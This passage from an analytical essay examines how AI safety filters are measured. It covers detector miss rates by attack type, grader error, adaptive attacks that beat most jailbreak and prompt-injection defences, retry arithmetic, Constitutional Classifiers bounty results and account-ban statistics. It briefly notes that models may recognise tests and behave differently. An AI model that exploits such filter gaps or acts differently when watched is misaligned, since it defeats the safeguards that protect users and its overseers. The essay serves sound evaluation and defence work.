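The limit also applies only to attempts that resemble the test, so a perfect score on last year's attacks puts no limit on how often next year's will succeed. Real misuse can also differ from test prompts less obviously, for instance when a user reveals a harmful purpose only gradually. OpenAI tests for this separately in conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals the purpose. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment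 tests, which check whether the model stays within its authorised tasks. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Averages that hide a weak category

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how far a filter's miss rate can change with the type of attack. The study used three publicly available prompt-injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two of different sizes from Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 family. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in an ordinary test set, then kept it fixed. The miss rates were as follows, with the number of attacks in brackets and an overall figure calculated from the study's counts:

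| Detector | Jailbreaks (396) | Direct injections (263) | Scams or misinformation planted in documents (60) | Planted instructions that change the AI's task (150) | All attacks (869) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6% | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 1.0% | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 30.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 8.3% | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 52.0% |

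The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model catches 99% of jailbreaks but only 31% of instructions that change the AI's task, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure by testing only that type of attack. The model's overall catch rate of 70% depends partly on the mix of attacks in the test set, because almost half of them are jailbreaks. With equal numbers of each type, it would catch 64%.

The detector that reached 99% also flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset, far above the 1% false-positive rate that Biswas had set on the ordinary prompts. The estimates for the smaller categories are rough. The 21.7% miss rate, for example, is based on 60 attacks and has a 95% confidence interval of 11.7% to 33.3%.

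The study's title refers to another finding, that the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the detectors only missed attacks that scored below their thresholds, which were between 0.4% and 2.8%, so any missed attack had to have a low score. The differences between attack types don't depend on this finding.

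A single accuracy figure can also conceal which kind of mistake a filter makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless, and ran the same items through 13 models. Four of them, all general-purpose language models that Hu used as filters, compare like this:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
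| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

The first two models are almost equally accurate, but gpt-4.1-mini misses more than three times as many harmful items, while Gemma-2-9B wrongly flags almost five times as many harmless ones. For a service where 1% of requests are harmful and these error rates hold, Gemma-2-9B is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 120 times as much damage as a false alarm.

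Llama-3.1-8B's results show why a test set needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both catch about 92% of the harmful prompts, but Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly every prompt, and its accuracy over the whole set is barely above 50%.

A low score may also mean that the test doesn't match the filter's purpose. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, but its policy covers only four types of harm, and the benchmarks include many others. A score can also be too high if the filter was trained on material similar to the test. Two of the dedicated classifiers had trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks, so Hu reported those results separately.

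### Errors in grading

The grader that marks a model's answers is a classifier too, and it makes both kinds of error. If the model's true failure rate is *q*, the grader recognises a share *s* of the unsafe answers, and it wrongly marks a share *e* of the safe ones as unsafe, then:

*reported failure rate = qs + (1 − q)e*

This has the same form as the formula for block counts, and it causes the same problem when failures are rare. Suppose a grader flags 80% of unsafe answers but also wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts will score 99.4%, and a model that fails four times as often will score 99.2%. In both cases, most of the reported failures are the grader's mistakes. A grader that is too lenient causes the opposite error, because a model can score 100% while giving unsafe answers that the grader misses.

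The labels in test sets are also uncertain. Hu had two newer language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, independently relabel 150 items. They agreed closely with the benchmark's labels, scoring 0.89 and 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless items, those scores mean the models disagreed with about 8 and 10 of the 150 labels, respectively. Some of these disagreements may be the models' errors. But where 5% or more of the labels are open to dispute, a score of 99% rather than 98% is little evidence that one filter is better than another.

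The wording of the question can also affect the results. Hu asked each model to answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag", then swapped the letters in a check on four models and three benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the model's main type of error switched from false alarms to missed harmful items, or the other way round. All four reversals involved Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B, so those models' figures in the table above may partly reflect the layout of the question. Hu studied filters, but a language model that grades answers performs much the same task.

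Mistakes in running a test can also change a published score. OpenAI misconfigured its original evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and corrected the results in September 2026.

### Testing one layer or the whole system

Tests of single layers can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Unit 42's comparison of three cloud platforms, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, is an example. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that advertises its own AI protection products in the article and so has a commercial interest in showing gaps in the platforms' built-in filters. Unit 42 did not name the platforms and finished the tests before March 10, 2025, so readers can learn little about current products from the results.

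Unit 42 ran the same language model on each platform, with every safety filter at its strictest setting. It used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts chosen because they had worked before.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak prompts that the input filter blocked | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Harmless prompts that the input filter blocked | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
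| Harmful answers after the input filter missed a prompt | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Platform 3 had the highest block rate, but it stopped only two more attacks than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of its 131 false positives, 95 were mathematics questions.

Platform 1's input filter missed nearly half of the 123 attacks, but only five led to a harmful answer, because the model itself refused most of those the filter missed. With the input filters switched off, the model stopped 109 of the 123 attacks on every platform, and the output filters caught between 8 and 13 of the remaining 14. The platforms therefore differed much less in how many harmful answers reached the user than in their input block rates. With the input filters on, Platforms 2 and 3 gave no harmful answers, but this doesn't prove that they are safe, since by the rule of three the result is compatible with a failure rate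 of about 2.4% on similar prompts.

Some of Unit 42's figures are inconsistent. Unit 42 reports that Platform 1's input filter missed 51 attacks, but blocking 65 of 123 would leave 58. It also gives two different sets of totals for the output filters. The broad pattern still holds, but small differences between the platforms aren't very reliable.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that testing models without filters can overstate danger. It tested ten published attack methods on seven models and added filters that checked both the prompt and the answer. The test set contained 417 harmful prompts in ten categories, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. Against GPT-4 Turbo without a filter, eight of the methods had success rates ranging from 6% to 97%. The next table gives the share of attempts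 that each filter missed, from the method it detected best to the one it detected worst.

| Filter | Attempts on GPT-4 Turbo that went undetected | Harmless prompts flagged in a separate test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 0–6% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 0–3% | 100% |
| LlamaGuard | 0–29% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0–50% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 0–67% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 3–100% | 12% |

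The middle column gives upper limits on the attacks' success rates, because the model may still refuse an attempt that goes undetected. The method that succeeded 97% of the time against the model alone got no attempts past o3, LlamaGuard or OpenAI's moderation service.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every method they tried. That conclusion is too easy to satisfy, because PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt in the separate test and would "detect" almost anything. The results for o3 are more convincing. It let through at most 6% of attempts by any method, although its 14% false-positive rate would be hard to accept on a busy service. (The harmless prompts dealt with the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.)

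A high jailbreak rate against a bare model is a poor estimate of what would happen on a service with good filters. The same caution applies to OpenAI's jailbreak figures for GPT-6 Astra, which were measured without the classifiers that run in the real product. But most of the attacks Xin and colleagues used were designed to defeat models without regard to filters, so the results don't show how the filters would perform against adaptive attackers, who see what a filter blocks and change their approach.

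How much a filter's misses matter also depends on the model behind it. Biswas ran planted instructions from the detector study against two small open models with no other defence, and about four in ten worked. The attacks that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. Unit 42's model refused most of what its filters missed, but an operator with a weaker model can't count on that.

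### Comparisons, gross failures and regressions

Many of these problems matter less when a tester compares two systems using the same prompts, grader and safeguards, because a flaw in the test may affect both systems similarly. OpenAI reran earlier models for its GPT-6 Astra card and warns readers not to compare the results directly with scores from older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra misbehaves less on those tasks, even if the monitor that raised the flags missed many cases.

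Testers also have to agree on the scoring rules. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that when Claude Fable 5's filters handed requests to a weaker model, independent testers scored the replacement answers differently. The testing company Artificial Analysis included them in Fable 5's score, while its competitor Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. These tests measured ability, but safety testers face the same choice. They could count a rerouted harmful request as a block or grade the weaker model's answer.

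Fixed sets are also good at exposing gross failures. A few hundred harmless prompts were enough to show that PromptGuard was unusable as Xin and colleagues had set it up. Similarly, a filter that blocks ordinary mathematics questions clearly has a problem, even without a precise estimate of real traffic.

The most valuable use of a fixed test set may be to catch regressions, cases where a new version does worse than an old one. The total score can hide regressions because two versions may both pass 990 of 1,000 prompts but fail on different ones. Developers learn more from a list of the prompts that only the new version fails than from the score.

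SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a large regression in refusals. SecureBio tested several versions of the model before its release in November 2026, using a benchmark of requests for help with evading biological screening. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

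Every version with the full production safeguards also refused every request, including the versions that SecureBio tested before the fix. A test of only the complete system would have given a perfect score throughout, even though one layer had largely stopped working on these requests. Testing layers separately can therefore reveal a loss of backup protection before it leads to harm. The perfect score after the fix is somewhat weaker evidence than a perfect score at the first attempt, because OpenAI made the change in response to failures on that benchmark. New prompts of the same kind would better show whether the underlying behaviour had improved.

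## Tests with attackers who adapt

Biswas's results showed that a block rate on known attacks depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. Attackers who adapt can change the mix that a filter faces. Suppose a filter catches 99% of nine kinds of attack but only 20% of a tenth. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, it blocks 91%. An attacker who can see which attempts fail will soon use only the tenth kind, and the same filter will block only 20%.

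Stored attacks also tend to work better against the system they were first used on than against others. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, took 62 series of attack messages that had each succeeded against one of three AI models, and replayed every series three times against each model. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded.

| Attacks first found against | Replayed on Claude Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
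| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

A tester using attacks collected against Opus would conclude that Gemini was the safest of the three and Opus the least safe, but would conclude the opposite using attacks collected against Gemini. The percentages are rough, since the first two rows are based on only 12 series each. But public test sets consist largely of attacks found against other, older systems, so we should expect those attacks to have a low success rate even against a defence that a determined attacker could beat.

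### Twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the best-known test of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 71% of the time against the most resistant, a filter called PIGuard.

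The 12 defenses covered most of the approaches then in use. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, and some train the model on examples of known attacks. Others put a separate filter in front of the model or use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One of the trained models had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% on tasks from the same benchmark.

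For the filters, they used 80 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents on which Abbasi and colleagues' full-text detector had raised no alerts. AgentDojo comes with a stock attack, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, stock attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
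| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, whichever filter was running. A vendor could have put any of these products in front of that model and truthfully reported that no attack succeeded, and so could someone who had installed nothing. (The ProtectAI row leaves out some tasks, so its 81% doesn't mean that the filter made matters worse.)

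The filters did make attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one. PIGuard also stopped 29% of the adaptive attacks, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers, but only a limited part of a defence.

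How far these results apply to a commercial service depends on the resources and information the attackers had. The automated search could send up to 800 queries per case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. It received the target's output and, for the filters, both the verdict and the confidence score. Against some of the other defences, the attacking program also had a description of how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be.

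Most real attackers have less access, since commercial filters don't normally show users their scores, and someone who sends hundreds of flagged requests may lose the account. I expect lower success rates in those conditions, but probably not low ones, given the results from the human half of the study. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, without seeing filter scores or knowing which defence, if any, was running. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that allow a comparison, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

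Nasr and colleagues did not test agents that fix their plan before they read any outside material, so that nothing in the material can change it. They left these out because the agents' design would have stopped the attacks in most of the chosen cases. Such agents can do only a limited range of tasks. Even so, the results apply to defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, and not to every way of building an agent.

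The contest's per-attempt success rates can also mislead. Depending on the model, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions beat a defence called MELON, a block rate of about 98% or better, but people still found 69 successful attacks on it. When PromptGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% when the model had no protection. The filter can hardly have helped the attackers, so the rate was probably higher because the contest paid for the shortest working attack. People who had found one would have kept submitting new versions, and each success would have counted again.

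### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1,000 attackers each try 100 times, the filter blocks about 99,000 of their 100,000 attempts. The company can accurately report that it blocks 99% of attacks, even though about 634 of the attackers got what they wanted.

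| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

The table also shows why small improvements near 100% are worth having. Increasing the block rate from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success from 69 to 693.

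Independence is a strong assumption, though, and repeated attempts can succeed more or less often than it predicts. Suppose two systems each let through 1% of attempts, so they get the same score on a single-attempt test. The first fails at random, while the second always fails on 1% of the things attackers ask for and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at the same goal, 63% of attackers have beaten the first system, but only 1% the second.

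Real systems seem to lie between the two. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100 on a benchmark of strong prompt-injection attacks. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and over 99% after 100, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Nasr and colleagues' results for PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini show the same pattern. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 82 queries. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the search would have succeeded in practically all of them within 800 queries, but it failed in about half.

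Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect. Jain and colleagues ran the replay experiment described above as a side study to their main work, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI model does a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacker who controls part of what the model reads tries to make it produce something forbidden. The attacker is also a language model. It sees the defending model's reply to each attempt and can try up to 15 times, while the defending model has no memory of earlier attempts. Each of three attacking models faced each of three defending models five times in each scenario, for a total of 945 contests.

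| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A tester who scored only first attempts would have reported no successful attacks against Opus or GPT-5.4. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, when Jain and colleagues stopped to save computing costs. Attackers succeeded in 108 of 13,189 attempts, so the defending models withstood 99.2% of attempts, but they lost 11.4% of contests.

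If each attempt had independently succeeded at the first-round rate of 0.3%, attackers would have won about 5% of contests within 15 attempts, less than half the real figure. Jain and colleagues tested directly whether learning made the difference. On three scenarios, with the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't see them won none of 36. The samples are small, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

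Memory also helps the defender. In a further experiment, giving the defending model a record of the earlier exchanges cut the attackers' wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. This is some support for checks that follow a user or an account over time, since a filter that evaluates each request separately doesn't account for the attacker's earlier attempts.

The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. Against the same three defending models, Opus won 17% of its contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%. An attack success rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing who attacked, how many tries they had, and how successes were scored. Jain and colleagues reported 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds in their conference abstract, slightly above the 7.9% to 16.8% in the later paper, and under a broader check, the same transcripts contain 152 successes instead of 108. None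 of these figures is a forecast for live traffic, because Jain and colleagues picked and revised the scenarios to be neither too easy nor too hard.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The main evidence that a filter can withstand attackers who adapt comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They are trained on synthetic examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"). Anthropic built them mainly to stop AI models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested them by paying people to break them.

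In the first test, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

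Anthropic then opened a system of this kind to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Nearly 14,000 people took part and 99.97% of them failed to get past all eight, but this rate is a poor measure of the system's safety, since a universal jailbreak is dangerous mostly because other people can reuse it.

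The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by acting on it. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated persistent users and fixed the weakness. The five days therefore aren't an estimate of how long a real attacker would need.

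The 2026 version has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes, so running it on every exchange adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a separate language model that reads the question and answer together. The 2025 version evaluated them separately, which left gaps. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

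In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million requests. Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low because the probe doesn't refuse requests by itself, but any attack it misses never reaches the second stage.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this system with three others, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

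| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Share of live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

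Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes it as the most robust system it has tested, and it may well be, but the vulnerability counts alone are weak evidence for that. At the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The counts also can't distinguish the last three systems from one another.

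Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Similarly, the first 183 testers of the earlier 2025 design found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, but later testers found four in the rebuilt version, after an average of 27 hours each.

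Refusals fell, but by less than it first appears. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from no increase. The 0.05% is a share of all requests to a different model during December 2025. The rebuilt 2025 design gives a closer comparison, with refusals falling from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all traffic flagged. Some flagged requests were presumably real attacks, so the false-positive rate should be slightly lower.

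Even a drop of a third means that the newer system would block fewer requests than the rebuilt 2025 design on the same traffic, yet its testers found fewer ways through. A company that used block counts to measure protection would have kept the older design.

### Effort as a measure

In the 2026 paper, Anthropic mainly measures robustness by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, but also reports how long testers took to find them. If an attacker sends another thousand hopeless requests, the share of attempts blocked rises even though the filter is no better, but the hours of skilled work before the first success stay the same. The effort required is also more directly relevant to *m*, the share of serious attempts that get through, because many people who would try for an hour won't try for a month.

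The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports the same kind of figure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the expert time needed for a universal jailbreak in the biological domain rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A block rate would probably not have shown either fact. Both models might have blocked well over 99% of a standard test set, even though an expert could jailbreak one in minutes and the other in several hours.

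The hours needed to break a system can be counted in more than one way. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's 2026 system reported 30 hours of work, while all the testers together put in 1,736 hours. The 30 hours reflect a talented attacker who happened to look in the right place, so a company that publishes only the successful testers' times makes its system look easier to break than it was for most people. The total is closer to the effort an average participant would need, since most found nothing, but publishing it alone makes the system look harder to break than it was for the best testers.

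The effort an attack takes can also drop sharply after the first success. A defense that takes thirty hours to break may protect against the first attacker but do very little against a second who has read about the method, until the company notices and repairs the flaw. Evaluations should therefore report time to repair alongside time to break. Effort measured in human hours will also overstate protection if an AI system can do most of the searching. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' search program was less reliable than the people in their contest, but I wouldn't assume that is still true.

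A jailbreak that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers noticeably worse. Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This loss of accuracy lowers the added help *U* that an attacker gets, but neither block rates nor times to bypass include it. Anthropic notes that the difference between the two jailbreaks is a reason for caution, because attackers can look for methods that do less damage to the answers.

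### Where a blocked attacker goes next

All of these tests end when the attacker succeeds against one system or gives up on it. Outside a test, an attacker who has been refused can try other approaches, such as splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces that a filter may allow one by one, as described earlier. If the filter blocks the first, open request but allows the pieces, the log shows one attack and one block, even though the attacker has the whole answer.

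Attackers can also switch to a different model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency linked the lower cost of these attacks to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". People can run an open model on their own machines, where no company filters the requests or counts the blocks. Resellers' traffic still passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can filter it and ban the accounts, though it may not know who is behind them.

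The NCSC's account shows that open models are a usable substitute for the leading commercial ones in at least some kinds of attack. It doesn't show that filters drove these attackers to open models, which they may have chosen because they were cheap. Martin also quotes the agency as saying that the tools used by the attacking agents "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and that the gain lies in speed, persistence and cost. For that sort of work, an open model somewhat behind the best may be good enough.

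How much a block prevents then depends on the substitute. If a filter stops *B* serious attempts, a share *d* of those attackers switch to something else, and the substitute is *u* times as useful to them, then roughly:

*attempts' worth of harm prevented = B × (1 − d × u)*

Suppose the filter stops 1,000 serious attempts and 80% of the attackers switch to a substitute. If the substitute is 90% as useful, the filter has prevented the equivalent of 280 attempts. If it is only 20% as useful, which might be the case where the best models can provide information that open ones can't, the filter has prevented the equivalent of 840. The block count is 1,000 in both cases. These numbers are invented, and I know of no good measurement of *d* or *u* for AI misuse. The formula also favors the filter, because it assumes that nobody who was refused later gets through the same system.

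Economists have measured substitution of this kind in terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988. After US airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. After the US fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell, but assassinations rose. The detectors worked at airports, and a count of confiscated guns would have shown that success but not the part of the violence that had moved to places without detectors.

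Switching methods could be easier for people who misuse AI than it was for hijackers. A hijacker who turns to kidnapping needs a new plan and new skills, while someone refused by one chatbot can paste the same request into another within a minute. But an attacker who has to leave the best model may end up with a much worse one. Airport security didn't make the alternatives to hijacking any less deadly. Enders and Sandler could see the shift because their data covered many types of attack, including those that metal detectors couldn't prevent. An AI company's logs cover only its own traffic, so a banned user who moves to an open model looks the same in them as one who gave up.

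## Enforcement figures from deployed AI systems

A banned user may also open another Claude account. If Anthropic bans that one too, the same person adds two bans to its total. Ban totals for four half-years are public, beginning with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
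| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

### What the appeals show

The low success rate of appeals caused an outcry in China in October 2026. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, presents the rate as proof that Anthropic bans people indiscriminately and that appealing is close to useless. It argues that the people who bother to appeal are mostly developers and heavy users, so Anthropic must have wronged many customers if it rejects nine in ten appeals.

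But the success rate would also be low if nearly all the bans were right. About 96.5% of bans led to no appeal, so neither the low success rate nor the fact that Anthropic reversed only 0.37% of its bans shows whether the other 99.6% were correct.

The 10.6% is neither the false-positive rate nor the share of bans that were mistaken. The false-positive rate for bans is the share of innocent accounts that Anthropic wrongly banned, and Anthropic does not publish the number of accounts. The share of mistaken bans could differ from 10.6% because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned. A wrongly banned customer with months of work in an account has a strong reason to appeal. Someone who lost a free account after two days may just sign up with a competitor, and a fraudster may abandon the account or send appeals by script.

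Suppose Anthropic reverses every mistaken ban that someone appeals, and no others. The number of mistaken bans then depends on how many of the wrongly banned users appealed:

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Mistaken bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% (the same as everyone else) | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
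| 1% | 4.2 million | 37% |

All four rows fit the published figures. If reviewers recognise only half of the mistakes that reach them, every estimate doubles. Reviewers may also have reversed some correct decisions out of leniency, which would lower the estimates.

The change in the success rate of appeals is more informative than the rate itself. At the previous half-year's rate of 3.3%, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, but Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. Either it was banning more people by mistake, different people were appealing, or its reviewers had become more lenient.

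### Why bans rose eightfold

Bans rose 7.9-fold and appeals 7.7-fold, but reversals rose 25-fold. Growth in Claude's users can't explain this alone, because it should have raised all three by about the same factor, but growth combined with more generous reviewing would fit. Bans also fell by 37% between late 2024 and early 2025. It seems very unlikely that Claude lost over a third of its users in those months, so the ban total probably doesn't follow the number of users closely.

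More abuse of the familiar kinds would also have raised all three counts together. Some separate evidence suggests that abuse became more serious. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of banned cyberattackers. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score also uses the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, so it isn't fully independent of the system that produced the bans. They chose the 832 accounts because these had left enough detail to study, and changes in such a small, selected group can't explain ten million extra bans.

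Mass account creation could produce numbers of that size. Anthropic describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people and companies in places where Claude isn't available. Operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 such accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer, used a network of 5,380 accounts.

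The accounts that Anthropic has publicly tied to particular laboratories are still a tiny part of the total. Adding the roughly 24,000 it disclosed in February 2026 to those in its September report gives somewhat under 40,000, or about 0.3% of the half-year's bans (and some of the September cases ran past June). But replacement can multiply the count without any new resellers. If a reseller needs a fixed number of working accounts at all times:

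*bans in a period = working accounts needed × length of period / average life of an account*

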